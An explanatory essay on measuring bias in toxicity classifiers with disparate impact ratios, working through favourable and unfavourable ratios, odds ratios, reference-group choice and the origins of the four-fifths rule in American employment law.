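# Disparate impact ratios and the four-fifths threshold as fairness measures for toxicity classifiers

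## What a toxicity classifier decides and whom it affects

A toxicity classifier is a machine-learning model that scores text for abusive, hateful or offensive content and flags it when the score passes a cutoff. Social media companies use these models to moderate posts, and AI developers use them to clean training data and screen chatbot prompts and responses. Researchers have repeatedly found that some of these models flag writing by certain groups, particularly Black Americans, more often than writing by others. One measure of that gap is the disparate impact ratio, which divides the rate at which a classifier gives one group a certain prediction by the rate for another group. Researchers usually treat a ratio between 0.8 and 1.2 as acceptable, a range that comes from a rule of thumb in American employment law.

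### How a text becomes a flag

Developers of toxicity classifiers define toxicity in different ways. The best-known classifier in research is Perspective API, a free online service from Jigsaw, a subsidiary of Google. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to drive someone out of a discussion. In their survey *Confronting Abusive Language Online*, Kiritchenko, Nejadgholi and Fraser (2020) prefer the word "abusive" and apply it to language ranging from profanity to threats. They add that categories such as hate speech and insult have unclear boundaries, and that a message one research team labels as hate speech may not meet another team's definition.

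A toxicity classifier takes in a text and returns a number, usually between 0 and 1, that rises with the model's confidence that the text is toxic. Whoever runs the classifier picks a cutoff, say 0.7, and the system flags every text that scores above it. Some services also return a yes-or-no decision. OpenAI's free moderation endpoint, for example, returns a flag along with a separate score for each category of harm, such as harassment, hate and violence.

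A score of 0.7 from Jigsaw's Perspective classifier often does not mean a 70% probability that a comment is toxic. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), a review of 241 papers that use or study Perspective, points out that the score does not measure how common toxic text is, how severe a comment is, or how many annotators would agree about it. Jigsaw normalised the scores against a dataset in which half the comments are toxic, unlike real comment sections. Researchers nevertheless used ad hoc cutoffs to label text as toxic, and often did not report them. Jigsaw also retrained the model without publishing version numbers. When one team rescored a standard set of prompts with a later version, the number that counted as toxic fell by a net 49%. A flag rate, and therefore a ratio of flag rates, applies only to one version of one model at one cutoff.

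The same bias in a model can lead to unequal treatment at one cutoff and not at another. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, tested toxic-bert, an openly available model trained on comments that Jigsaw released. The sentence "That Christian guy is pointing a gun at that lady" scored 0.68, and the same sentence with "Muslim" in place of "Christian" scored 0.90. A moderator who sets the cutoff at 0.70 flags only the sentence about the Muslim man. A cutoff of 0.60 flags both sentences, and a cutoff of 0.95 flags neither.

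The consequences of a flag depend on the operator. According to Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022), one model predicts whether a post is hate speech, and separate enforcement software then deletes the post, demotes it or sends it to a human reviewer. The social network Bluesky began an experiment in October 2025 that puts toxic replies from strangers behind an extra click but leaves them readable, partly because the detection may be wrong (Bluesky, 2026). According to its *Progress Update*, Bluesky also lowers such replies in search results and notifications.

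Toxicity classifiers also filter training data. Google and DeepMind have scored text collections with Perspective and removed what it flagged before training language models. Hartmann and colleagues argue that this filtering removes a disproportionate amount of African American English and LGBTQ content, so the resulting models handle those communities' language less well. A flag can also stop a chatbot from replying. Sample code in NVIDIA's *OpenAI Moderations API*, a documentation page for chatbot guardrail software, makes the bot refuse to respond whenever OpenAI's classifier flags the user's message. OpenAI advises developers to treat the scores as signals, not as an automatic decision to block. It warns that even a chatbot's refusal can trigger a flag if it discusses harmful content.

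A flag rate counts every outcome the same way, whether a post is deleted or a reply is hidden behind one extra click. To know how much a disparity harms people, a reader also has to know what the operator does with the flags.

These classifiers were widely used in 2025 and 2026. Bluesky ran them on replies. Meta announced in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) that it would move enforcement to more advanced AI systems wherever they consistently beat its existing ones in tests. People would still make the final decisions on appeals over disabled accounts. OpenAI's endpoint and downloadable models such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma screen the inputs and outputs of chatbots.

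Perspective's last day of service will be 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw stopped taking new usage requests after February 2026 and offers no help with migration. It says it is closing the service because AI capabilities have advanced and demand for a standalone tool has shrunk. After the shutdown, fairness researchers will be unable to rerun published comparisons that relied on Perspective's scores. Hartmann and colleagues have preserved part of the record by releasing its scores for 5.9 million text snippets from 77 datasets.

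### Where the labels come from

Developers train a classifier on texts that people have marked as toxic or not. Toxic examples are hard to collect because they are rare. *Large Scale Crowdsourcing and Characterization of Twitter Abusive Behavior* (Founta, Djouvas and colleagues, 2018) puts the share of abusive tweets between 0.1% and 3%, depending on the type of abuse. At the low end, a random sample of 10,000 tweets would contain about ten examples of that type, too few to train on.

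Researchers therefore search for toxic posts. Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, took a list of terms that internet users had reported as hate speech, found Twitter users whose tweets contained them, and drew about 25,000 tweets with a listed term from those users' timelines. The list was crude and pulled in harmless tweets containing "charlie" or "bird". Founta and colleagues collected 32 million tweets over eleven days from Twitter's public stream, which provided 1% of all traffic. They drew seven-eighths of their final sample at random and the rest from tweets that had a strongly negative tone and at least one offensive word.

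Annotators, usually paid online workers, then label the text. Three or more people marked each tweet for Davidson and colleagues, and five did so for Founta and colleagues. The majority's choice became the label, and Davidson and colleagues left out tweets on which no majority formed. In the Davidson sample, a majority called 76% of the tweets offensive, but the annotators were unanimous on only 53%. Nearly a quarter of the sample is therefore labeled offensive even though at least one annotator disagreed, and a classifier trained on the merged labels gets no information about where people disagreed over what is toxic.

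How tweets are collected also determines how much toxicity the dataset contains. About four in five tweets in the keyword sample were labeled offensive or hateful, compared with at most a few in a hundred on Twitter overall. A classifier's rates on such a sample can therefore be far from its rates on a live platform.

### Four rates

As an invented example, suppose members of one group write 1,000 posts, annotators mark 100 of them as toxic, and a classifier flags 170.

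| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled toxic | 80 (true positives) | 20 (false negatives) | 100 |
| Labelled non-toxic | 90 (false positives) | 810 (true negatives) | 900 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

The **flag rate** is the share of the group's posts that the classifier flags (170 out of 1,000, or 17%). The **base rate** is the share labeled toxic (100 out of 1,000, or 10%). The **false positive rate** (FPR) is the share of non-toxic posts that the classifier flags (90 out of 900, or 10%). The **false negative rate** (FNR) is the share of toxic posts that it misses (20 out of 100, or 20%).

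An FPR of 10% means that the classifier flags 10% of non-toxic posts, not that 10% of its flags are mistakes. In this table, more than half of the flags (90 of 170) are mistakes, because non-toxic posts outnumber toxic ones nine to one and even a modest error rate on them produces many mistakes.

The four rates are tied together by simple arithmetic:

flag rate = base rate × (1 − FNR) + (1 − base rate) × FPR

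With the numbers above, the flag rate is 0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.08 + 0.09 = 0.17. A group's flag rate can therefore be high because many of its posts are toxic, because the classifier wrongly flags many of its non-toxic posts, or both.

Anyone with texts and a classifier can compute the flag rate, but the other three rates also require labels for which posts are toxic. An "error" in the FPR or FNR is a disagreement between the classifier and the merged votes of the annotators. Researchers without labels sometimes take a shortcut. Ghimire ran toxic-bert on 20,000 tweets, half in African American English and half in Standard American English, and reported a higher FPR for African American English at every cutoff between the extremes. As Ghimire acknowledges, the calculation assumes that all the tweets are benign. This makes every flag a false positive, so the FPR equals the flag rate.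 The result therefore shows that toxic-bert has a higher flag rate for African American English, but not how many of those flags were mistaken.

### Authors and targets

In this literature, "group" can mean either the people who write the texts (an author group) or the people the texts are about (a target group). Ghimire's two sentences about a man with a gun differ in their target, and neither indicates who wrote it. The tweets in African American English differ from the others in their presumed authors.

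*Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (Surana, 2026) sorts 20,000 test comments by the identities they mention. The comments come from Civil Comments, a public collection of 1.8 million comments, 8% of them labeled toxic. Most mention no identity. At a cutoff of 0.5, a standard model's error rate was about 20 percentage points higher on comments that mention white people than on comments that mention no identity. The gap was 17 points for Black people and 4 points for Christians. Some of these subsets are small (146 comments mention Black people), but the error rate was higher for all eight identities. The model's confidence was also less reliable on comments that mention an identity, so a score of 0.85 did not mean the same chance of being right for every group.

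A flag harms the author of a comment but protects the target of an insult, who is harmed when the classifier misses it. A high flag rate on comments about Muslims could mean that the classifier reacts to the word "Muslim", or that Muslims receive more abuse and the classifier catches it. The same community can also be harmed both as authors and as targets. Kiritchenko and colleagues cite Black activists who reported that Facebook deleted posts about their own experiences of racism, and Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective over-flags African American English while missing hate against marginalised groups.

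Reducing a classifier's bias related to demographic terms may not reduce its bias related to the writer's dialect. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) discusses demographic terms in its section on bias. The company filled template sentences such as "[subject] is selfish" with either a demographic group or a random object to create matched hateful and harmless examples. Adding 69,000 synthetic examples raised an earlier model's average precision on hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551. These templates teach a model something about who is under attack, but they don't vary the writer's dialect.

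### Why dialect stands in for race

Studies of author groups are difficult because tweets do not list their authors' race, and Davidson and colleagues describe such information as "often unavailable or unreliable" on social media. Researchers have turned instead to African American English (AAE), a dialect with its own grammar that many Black Americans use. An AAE speaker may write "She at the library studying" where Standard American English (SAE) has "She is at the library studying". Halevy, Harris and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating Racial Biases in Toxic Language Detection with an Equity-Based Ensemble Framework*, treat the dialect as a proxy for racial identity where authors' race is unknown.

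These studies identify dialect with a model rather than hand labels. The model, built by Blodgett and colleagues on Twitter data, estimates from the text alone the probability that a tweet is in AAE. Researchers then need another cutoff to decide which tweets count as AAE. Blodgett and colleagues used a probability of 0.8 or more. Halevy and colleagues lowered the cutoff to 0.6 because so few tweets reached 0.8, and even then only 6,205 of the 134,457 tweets in their largest merged dataset counted as AAE. They found similar patterns when they repeated the analysis at 0.8, which is some evidence that the choice of cutoff did not drive their results.

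The proxy is still imprecise. Many Black authors write in SAE at least some of the time, and those posts are counted in the comparison group. A short tweet also gives the dialect model little evidence. In Ghimire's examples, the model gave the bare abbreviation "Smh" ("shaking my head") a 0.90 probability of being AAE. It gave "Roll Tide Roll!!! 2013 BCS National Champions", a cheer for the University of Alabama's football team, a 0.975 probability of belonging with the language of white users. Neither text contains grammar that marks a dialect, so the model must be relying on vocabulary and topic.

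There is still a good argument for measuring dialect. A toxicity classifier that takes only text as input has no access to the author's race, so any bias against Black authors has to enter through features of their writing, and dialect is an obvious candidate. A gap in flag rates between AAE and SAE is fairly direct evidence of how a classifier treats dialect. Converting it into a figure for Black and white authors would also require estimating how often each group writes in each dialect.

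## The favourable ratio, the unfavourable ratio, and values above or below one

Researchers can express a gap in flag rates by subtracting one group's rate from the other's or by dividing one by the other. Halevy and colleagues divided, and they did it twice. Their **favourable ratio** (DI_fav) compares how often a classifier lets each group's tweets through. Their **unfavourable ratio** (DI_unfav) compares how often it flags them:

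DI_fav = P(non-toxic prediction | AAE) / P(non-toxic prediction | SAE)

DI_unfav = P(toxic prediction | AAE) / P(toxic prediction | SAE)

The vertical bar means "given", so P(toxic prediction | AAE) is the AAE flag rate. Halevy and colleagues computed both ratios because they thought that which prediction counts as favourable in toxicity detection is subjective.

Halevy and colleagues used the two ratios because neither formula uses the annotators' labels. In their test set from the Davidson tweets, only about 13 of the 502 AAE tweets had a non-toxic label, so changing the prediction on one of those tweets would move the AAE false positive rate by almost 8 percentage points. The two ratios use all 502 tweets, but they can't show whether the flags were correct.

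Halevy and colleagues also call the quantity a "predictive parity ratio", but in the fairness literature predictive parity usually means equal precision, where precision is the share of flagged texts that are toxic. In the invented example from the previous section, the classifier flagged 170 of a group's 1,000 posts and annotators had marked 80 of those as toxic, so its precision was 47%. If it flags 85 of another group's 1,000 posts and 40 of those are toxic, its precision is again 47% and predictive parity holds. But the flag rates are 17% and 8.5%, so the unfavourable ratio is 2.0. Equal flag rates are usually called demographic parity. *Common fairness metrics*, a documentation page for Fairlearn, a free toolkit from Microsoft, defines demographic parity this way and notes that it ignores the true labels.

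### How one ratio constrains the other

Let p be the flag rate for AAE tweets and q the flag rate for SAE tweets. The classifier lets through every tweet that it doesn't flag, so the shares it lets through are 1 − p and 1 − q:

DI_unfav = p / q

DI_fav = (1 − p) / (1 − q)

The two ratios lie on opposite sides of one unless the flag rates are equal, in which case both ratios equal one. If p is larger than q, the unfavourable ratio is above one, and 1 − p is smaller than 1 − q, so the favourable ratio is below one. If p is smaller than q, the reverse holds.

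Their distances from one can be very different:

DI_unfav − 1 = (p − q) / q

1 − DI_fav = (p − q) / (1 − q)

The distance of each ratio from one is the gap in flag rates between the two groups, divided by a share of the SAE tweets. The unfavourable ratio uses the share that the classifier flags, and the favourable ratio uses the share that it doesn't flag. The ratio for whichever prediction is rarer among SAE tweets is therefore further from one.

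| AAE flag rate | SAE flag rate | Gap | DI_unfav | DI_fav | DI_unfav / DI_fav |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 2% | 4 points | 3.00 | 0.96 | 3.13 |
| 30% | 10% | 20 points | 3.00 | 0.78 | 3.86 |
| 60% | 40% | 20 points | 1.50 | 0.67 | 2.25 |
| 98% | 80% | 18 points | 1.23 | 0.10 | 12.25 |

The flag rates of 6% for AAE tweets and 2% for SAE tweets are invented, but they are plausible for a platform where few posts are toxic. The 98% and 80% are the shares of AAE and SAE tweets that annotators marked as toxic in the Davidson collection, so a classifier that copied the annotators perfectly would have those flag rates. At 6% and 2%, AAE tweets are three times as likely to be flagged, while 94% of them and 98% of SAE tweets get through. At 98% and 80%, AAE tweets are only 1.23 times as likely to be flagged but one-tenth as likely to get through.

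The favourable and unfavourable ratios are usually not reciprocals of each other. With flag rates of 6% and 2%, the unfavourable ratio is 3.00, whose reciprocal is 0.33, but the favourable ratio is 0.96. The two are reciprocals only when the flag rates are equal or add up to 100%, as 60% and 40% do. One ratio alone doesn't determine the other either. With flag rates of 30% and 10%, the unfavourable ratio is still 3.00, but the favourable ratio is 0.78.

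Together, the two ratios determine both flag rates. The SAE flag rate is

q = (1 − DI_fav) / (DI_unfav − DI_fav)

and multiplying it by the unfavourable ratio gives the AAE flag rate. This is handy when a paper prints the two ratios and leaves out the flag rates. It works badly when both ratios are close to one, because rounding then swamps the small differences in the formula.

The favourable ratio can't be lower than 1 − p, since its denominator is at most one. A classifier that flags 20% of AAE tweets or fewer therefore has a favourable ratio of at least 0.8, the bottom of the usual acceptance band, even if it flags no SAE tweets. The unfavourable ratio can't be higher than 1/q. If a classifier flags 80% of SAE tweets, the ratio can't exceed 1.25, even if it flags every AAE tweet. A researcher will therefore almost always get a reassuring number by reporting only the favourable ratio on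 ordinary platform traffic, or only the unfavourable ratio on a sample in which most tweets contain slurs.

Raghavan and Kim, in *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, describe the same effect in hiring. An employer who hires 2% of white applicants and 1.5% of Black applicants has a ratio of 0.75, below the four-fifths threshold, although the gap is only half a percentage point. An employer who hires 90% of white applicants and 73% of Black applicants has a ratio of 0.81, above the threshold, with a gap of 17 points. Raghavan and Kim doubt that the more selective employer poses the greater threat to equal opportunity. Comparing rejection rates instead reverses the result. The selective employer rejects the two groups at almost identical rates (a ratio of 1.01), while the other rejects Black applicants 2.7 times as often as white applicants.

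There is still a reasonable case for ratios. *No-Free-Fairness* (2026), a theoretical paper on trade-offs in machine learning, argues that a plain difference ignores the size of the original risk. For example, a risk of 2% is only one point higher than a risk of 1%, but it is twice as large. Epidemiologists use the same ratio, which they call relative risk, to measure disproportionate harm. I think this argument supports the unfavourable ratio on a platform where flags are rare, because people who write in AAE would see three times as many of their posts flagged. It gives little support to the favourable ratio there. A ratio of 3.0 also does not show that only four more posts in every hundred are flagged, so a paper should print the two flag rates next to it.

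### Which direction counts as a disadvantage

If a flag harms the person who wrote the text, a favourable ratio below one indicates a disadvantage to AAE authors, because the classifier lets through a smaller share of their tweets. An unfavourable ratio above one indicates the same disadvantage, because the classifier flags a larger share. A later section covers cases where it is doubtful that a flag harms the writer.

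When Halevy and colleagues introduce the measure, they say that for both ratios a value below one means bias against the protected group, in their case AAE authors, and a value above one means bias in its favour. This is correct for the favourable ratio but backwards for the unfavourable one. In their analysis, they interpret the unfavourable ratio correctly. One of their models flagged AAE tweets less often than SAE tweets, which put its unfavourable ratio below one, and they described it as biased in favour of AAE. A reader who applied their stated rule to the unfavourable ratios in their tables would reach the opposite conclusion.

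The confusion comes from employment and lending, where the prediction of interest is usually a benefit. AWS's *Disparate Impact (DI)*, a documentation page for Amazon's machine-learning platform, gives the example of a model that approves loans for 60% of middle-aged applicants and 50% of applicants of other ages. The ratio is 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83, so the other applicants are worse off. AWS always computes the ratio on the prediction coded as 1. Developers of toxicity classifiers normally code "toxic" as 1, so the same software would return the unfavourable ratio. A value of 3.0 would then mean that the classifier flags the protected group three times as often, whereas in the loan example a value above one favours that group. Users should check what 1 stands for, or recode the predictions so that 1 means "let through".

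### The odds ratio

Dividing the unfavourable ratio by the favourable ratio gives a third measure, the odds ratio:

DI_unfav / DI_fav = [p / (1 − p)] / [q / (1 − q)]

The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. At a flag rate of 6%, the odds of a flag are 6 to 94, or about 0.064. At 2% they are 2 to 98, or about 0.020. The odds ratio, shown in the last column of the table above, is therefore 3.13.

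Researchers who study discrimination borrowed the measure from medicine, where it has a long history. *A survey on measuring indirect discrimination in machine learning* (2015) lists it, and *Can everyday AI be ethical* (2018) defines it as above, as one ratio divided by the other. The favourable ratio also has a counterpart in medical statistics, the "survival ratio", which *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (2023) defines as the risk ratio with the two outcomes swapped. Researchers running a drug trial can therefore report either how many more patients died or how many fewer survived.

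The odds ratio gives the same size of disparity whichever prediction the researcher counts, because the odds ratio for getting through is exactly one divided by the odds ratio for drawing a flag. But people misread it. At flag rates of 98% and 80%, the odds ratio is 12.25, but AAE tweets are not 12 times as likely to draw a flag. Whenever the flag rates differ, the odds ratio is further from one than both the unfavourable ratio and the inverted favourable ratio. People devised thresholds such as 0.8 for ratios of rates, so these thresholds have no clear meaning for an odds ratio.

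### Pass rates and fail rates

Employment lawyers faced this problem in the 1970s, when they had to decide whether to compare applicants' pass rates or failure rates on a test. Watkins and Chen (2024), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, credit the law professor Elaine Shoben with noticing that the two comparisons can produce apparently contradictory evidence. They cite her articles *Probing the Discriminatory Effects of Employee Selection Procedures with Disparate Impact Analysis* (1977) and *Differential Pass-Fail Rates in Employment Testing* (1978).

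In *Employment Discrimination*, the statistician Joseph Gastwirth (1992) imagines a test that excludes 5% of Black applicants and 2.5% of white applicants. Black applicants fail twice as often, which looks like a serious disparity. But 95% of them pass, against 97.5% of white applicants, and the ratio of these pass rates is 0.97, which easily satisfies the four-fifths rule. According to Gastwirth, the federal guidelines use only pass rates, while the Supreme Court has considered both pass and fail rates without indicating when each is appropriate.

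The choice between the two ratios mattered in *Council 31 v. Ward*, a 1992 case about layoffs. The employer dismissed 130 of 1,512 Black employees (8.6%) and 87 of 2,900 white employees (3.0%). The plaintiffs compared dismissal rates and got 3.0/8.6, or 0.35, far below four-fifths. The employer compared retention rates and got 0.94. A lower court ruled for the employer without a trial, but the appeals court reversed. Gastwirth calculates that a gap this large would arise by chance less than one time in a million. Even if all 217 people dismissed had been Black, the employer would have kept 86% of its Black employees and all of its white employees, so the retention ratio would have been 0.86, still above four-fifths.

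A classifier that flags few posts is like this employer, with flags in place of dismissals. Nearly any such classifier would pass the four-fifths threshold on the favourable ratio, which corresponds to retention.

Shoben proposed replacing the four-fifths comparison with a statistical test of the difference between two proportions. This removes the contradiction between the pass-rate and fail-rate ratios, because the gap between two pass rates is always the same size as the gap between the two fail rates. The contradiction arises only with ratios, although Watkins and Chen describe it as one between differences in selection and non-selection rates. *The Federal Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978)* (2001) quotes Shoben's further objection that a ratio alone ignores the size of the gap and the number of people tested.

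Raghavan and Kim point out that with enough data, even tiny differences become statistically significant. A platform with millions of posts would therefore find a significant gap between almost any two groups, and would still have to decide whether the gap was large enough to matter.

### Choosing the reference group

The reference group is the group in the denominator. Swapping the two groups turns the ratio into its reciprocal, so 3.0 becomes 0.33 and 0.96 becomes 1.04. The plaintiffs in *Council 31* divided the white dismissal rate by the Black one because the reverse ratio, 2.87, is awkward to compare with a threshold of 0.8.

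Researchers have two main ways to pick the reference group. The federal guidelines compare each group with the one that has the highest selection rate. A definition that Michael Feldman and colleagues published in 2015, which Watkins and Chen reproduce, uses the majority group instead. Watkins and Chen object that the two agree only if the majority has the highest selection rate. When a minority does better than the majority, the ratio under the 2015 definition is above one. Only ratios of 0.8 or less meet that definition of disparate impact, so it can't be used to detect the majority's disadvantage.

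For AAE and SAE the choice seldom matters, because SAE tweets are both the large majority and usually the ones that classifiers flag less. It matters more with three or more groups. Suppose that a classifier flags 6% of posts by group A, the majority, 4% by group B and 12% by group C:

| | Flag rate | DI_unfav, reference A | DI_unfav, reference B | DI_fav, reference A | DI_fav, reference B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
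| Group A | 6% | 1.00 | 1.50 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Group B | 4% | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.00 |
| Group C | 12% | 2.00 | 3.00 | 0.94 | 0.92 |

Group C's unfavourable ratio is 2.0 against the majority and 3.0 against the best-treated group, although the classifier's behaviour is the same. *Affinity Clustering Framework for Data Debiasing Using Pairwise Distribution Discrepancy* (2023) uses a fixed reference group. It compares "Black" and "Other" separately with "White" and reports each measure twice. Merging groups B and C into a single "minority" group would be worse, because it would hide both group C's high flag rate and group B's low one. If the two groups are the same size, their combined flag rate is 8% and the ratio against the majority is 1.33. For this reason, Watkins and Chen criticise definitions that force every comparison into two groups.

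They suggest dividing each group's rate of the good outcome by the highest such rate and reporting the lowest result. For two groups, this gives the smaller of the ratio and its reciprocal, so it no longer matters which group is in the denominator. With a threshold of 0.8, any ratio between 0.8 and 1.25 then passes. (Their paper prints the upper limit as 1/(1 − 0.8), which is 5, but the reciprocal of 0.8 is 1.25.) The result still depends on which outcome is counted. At flag rates of 6% and 2%, the smaller value is 0.33 for flags and 0.96 for posts let through.

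Fairlearn's ratio function also divides the lowest rate by the highest, so its result never exceeds one. In its example, the model predicts 1 for 75% of one group and 50% of each of two others, and the function returns 0.67. If 1 means "toxic", the classifier treats the group in the denominator worst. Counting the texts let through instead gives rates of 25%, 50% and 50%, and a ratio of 0.5. Neither ratio shows which group is at a disadvantage, so the user has to look at the rates. Fairlearn also warns that the more groups a researcher compares, the more likely one of them is to fail a test by chance, particularly when the groups are small.

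Swapping the outcomes is a different operation from swapping the groups, and Watkins and Chen confuse the two in one formula. They write P₀ and N₀ for the numbers of people in the protected group who receive the positive and the negative outcome, and P₁ and N₁ for the same numbers in the reference group. The ratio for the positive outcome is

[P₀ / (P₀ + N₀)] / [P₁ / (P₁ + N₁)] = (1 + N₁/P₁) / (1 + N₀/P₀)

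which they give correctly. For the ratio with the outcomes swapped, they print the reciprocal of this expression, (1 + N₀/P₀) / (1 + N₁/P₁). That is the ratio with the groups swapped. Swapping the outcomes means exchanging every P with the N of the same group:

[N₀ / (P₀ + N₀)] / [N₁ / (P₁ + N₁)] = (1 + P₁/N₁) / (1 + P₀/N₀)

Suppose each group has 1,000 tweets, with flag rates of 6% and 2%, and getting through counts as the positive outcome. Then P₀ = 940, N₀ = 60, P₁ = 980 and N₁ = 20, and the ratio for the positive outcome is 0.96. For the swapped outcome, the printed expression gives 1.04, while the corrected one gives 50/16.67, or 3.0, which is the unfavourable ratio. Watkins and Chen are still right that changing the outcome changes the ratio, but the error makes the change look smaller than it is.

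### When a ratio has no value

A ratio is undefined when its denominator is zero, which can happen even when a classifier treats the two groups identically. A classifier that flags every text has p = q = 1, so its unfavourable ratio is 1/1 = 1 and its favourable ratio is 0/0. A classifier that flags nothing has a favourable ratio of 1 and an unfavourable ratio of 0/0.

If a classifier flags some AAE tweets and no SAE tweets, the unfavourable ratio has a denominator of zero and therefore no finite value, although the disparity is real. A small but nonzero denominator makes the ratio unstable. If a classifier flags 3 of 1,000 AAE tweets and 1 of 1,000 SAE tweets, the unfavourable ratio is 3.0, and one more flagged SAE tweet cuts it to 1.5.

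In their appendix, Halevy and colleagues use a score of 0 to mark a missing metric or a division error. This is an unfortunate choice because 0 is also a legitimate value. A favourable ratio of 0 means the classifier flagged every AAE tweet and let through at least some SAE tweets, which is the most extreme disadvantage the ratio can show.

Entering undefined ratios as 0 may explain an odd result in their paper. They trained a classifier ten times on tweets labeled for hate speech, using MinDiff, a technique that penalises a model for scoring two groups differently. The average favourable ratio was 0.400 and the average unfavourable ratio was 0.600, although no single classifier can have both ratios below one. These averages fit a mixture of four runs that flagged nothing and six that flagged everything, with each undefined ratio entered as 0. The same mixture reproduces the reported spread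 across runs (0.516 for both ratios) and, in both dialects, the average false positive rate of 0.600 and false negative rate of 0.400. It doesn't fit the reported accuracy of 93%, since a classifier that flags everything would be wrong about most tweets, so the explanation remains a guess. If it is correct, the classifier treated AAE and SAE tweets identically in all ten runs, and the apparent disparity came entirely from entering undefined ratios as 0.

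## The four-fifths rule in American employment law

The acceptance band that researchers apply to toxicity classifiers comes from the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that American enforcement agencies have used to decide which hiring practices to examine more closely. The rule is a small part of the legal doctrine of disparate impact. Under this doctrine, a practice that formally treats everyone alike but burdens a protected group can be unlawful, even if nobody meant to discriminate, unless the employer can justify it. The disparate impact ratio is named after the doctrine, but courts treat a ratio as one possible piece of evidence at the start of a case.

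### Griggs and the statute

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits employers from discriminating because of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. Many employers at the time screened applicants with written tests. Raghavan and Kim explain that deliberate discrimination clearly violated the new law, but that the legal status of tests with an unintended racial impact was uncertain.

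In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), an electric utility required a high school diploma or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Neither requirement was significantly related to job performance, and both disproportionately excluded Black workers. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court ruled against the company because it read Title VII as also covering "practices that are fair in form, but discriminatory in operation".

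Lawyers still disagree about how far *Griggs* goes. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which interprets the law for the executive branch, concludes in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that courts should use disparate impact only to detect practices that probably reflect intentional discrimination. It cites evidence that Duke Power had rigidly segregated its jobs by race and introduced a new written test on the day Title VII took effect. This conclusion is hard to reconcile with the ruling. The justices accepted the finding that the company had no discriminatory intent, and wrote that Congress had aimed the law at the consequences of employment practices, not simply the motives behind them.

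In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), the Supreme Court held that a racial imbalance between types of jobs was not enough to start a disparate impact case. An appeals court had ruled otherwise for an Alaskan salmon cannery whose cannery workers were mostly nonwhite and whose other workers were mostly white. The Supreme Court required plaintiffs to identify the specific practice that caused the gap, reasoning that employers who had to answer for every imbalance would adopt racial quotas. It also left plaintiffs with the burden of persuading the court that a practice had no business justification. In the Civil Rights Act of 1991, Congress moved that burden to the employer and wrote disparate impact into the text of Title VII.

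### The three steps of a case

A disparate impact case under the 1991 text has three steps. First, the plaintiff shows, usually with statistics, that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact. This is called a prima facie case, meaning enough evidence to require an answer. Second, the employer can defend the practice by showing that it is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". Third, if the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with a smaller impact.

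Suppose a warehouse requires applicants to lift 40 kilograms, and 90% of men but only 30% of women pass. The ratio of pass rates, 0.33, is strong evidence at the first step if enough people took the test. The warehouse can answer that its workers regularly move crates of that weight. The women can reply that two workers always share the heaviest crates, so a 20-kilogram test would pick equally capable staff, and that the warehouse refuses to use it. Any of these arguments could decide the case without changing the ratio.

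Even the first step requires choosing a comparison population before doing the division. Watkins and Chen imagine a fire department that serves Brooklyn but hires from all of New York City. A lawyer who thinks it hires too few women could compare its firefighters with the population of Brooklyn or with that of the whole city. Some real cases have failed because the plaintiffs chose too broad a population.

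Checking whether a classifier's ratio is above 0.8 is only part of this first step. Title VII governs employment, so it does not cover how a platform treats its users' posts.

### Where the 80% came from

Watkins and Chen trace the four-fifths rule to regulatory guidance that California issued in 1972. They looked for an official, written reason for the number and found none, but they did find an anecdote in a book on employment testing by Dan Biddle. According to Biddle, some members of the committee behind the guidance favored 70%, others favored 90%, and they settled on 80%.

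Biddle describes a second compromise, over statistics. Some of those involved wanted a statistical test as the main step but knew that the state's enforcement consultants could not realistically run one. The committee therefore put the 80% comparison first, and an employer who passed it faced no significance test.

If Biddle's account is right, nobody derived the number from data on discrimination or from a view about how large a gap must be to harm people. If the camp that favored a lower threshold had wanted 60%, the rule might now be three-quarters. The account is secondhand, but it fits the lack of any official explanation.

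The earliest federal document that Watkins and Chen found is a 1974 memo in which the Office of Federal Contract Compliance, the part of the Labor Department that policed government contractors, made the four-fifths rule a trigger for further scrutiny. Federal agencies still had conflicting guidelines on employment tests. In 1978, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, settled on a common set with the Civil Service Commission, the Labor Department and the Justice Department. The guidelines appeared in the Federal Register on 25 August as the EEOC's *Adoption by Four Agencies of Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978)* (1978).

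The agencies needed a quick way to choose cases. Watkins and Chen cite a 1978 interview with Eleanor Holmes Norton, then chair of the EEOC, about the need to sort through as many as 80,000 investigations a year. Anyone with an employer's hiring figures can calculate the ratio in a few seconds by dividing one percentage by another.

### What the Guidelines ask for

The rule is in section 1607.4(D) of title 29 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2024). An investigator works out the selection rate for each race, sex or ethnic group, meaning the share of its applicants whom the employer hires, promotes or passes, and then divides each rate by the highest one. In an example from Raghavan and Kim, 67% of Black applicants and 90% of white applicants pass a test, so the ratio is 0.74. The agencies "generally" regard a ratio below four-fifths as evidence of adverse impact, the Guidelines' term for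 disparate impact, and generally do not regard a higher ratio as such evidence.

The rule can also detect a disadvantage to men or to white applicants, because the highest rate is always the denominator. This fits the Office of Legal Counsel's reading of the statute, under which disparate impact protections apply equally to majority and minority groups.

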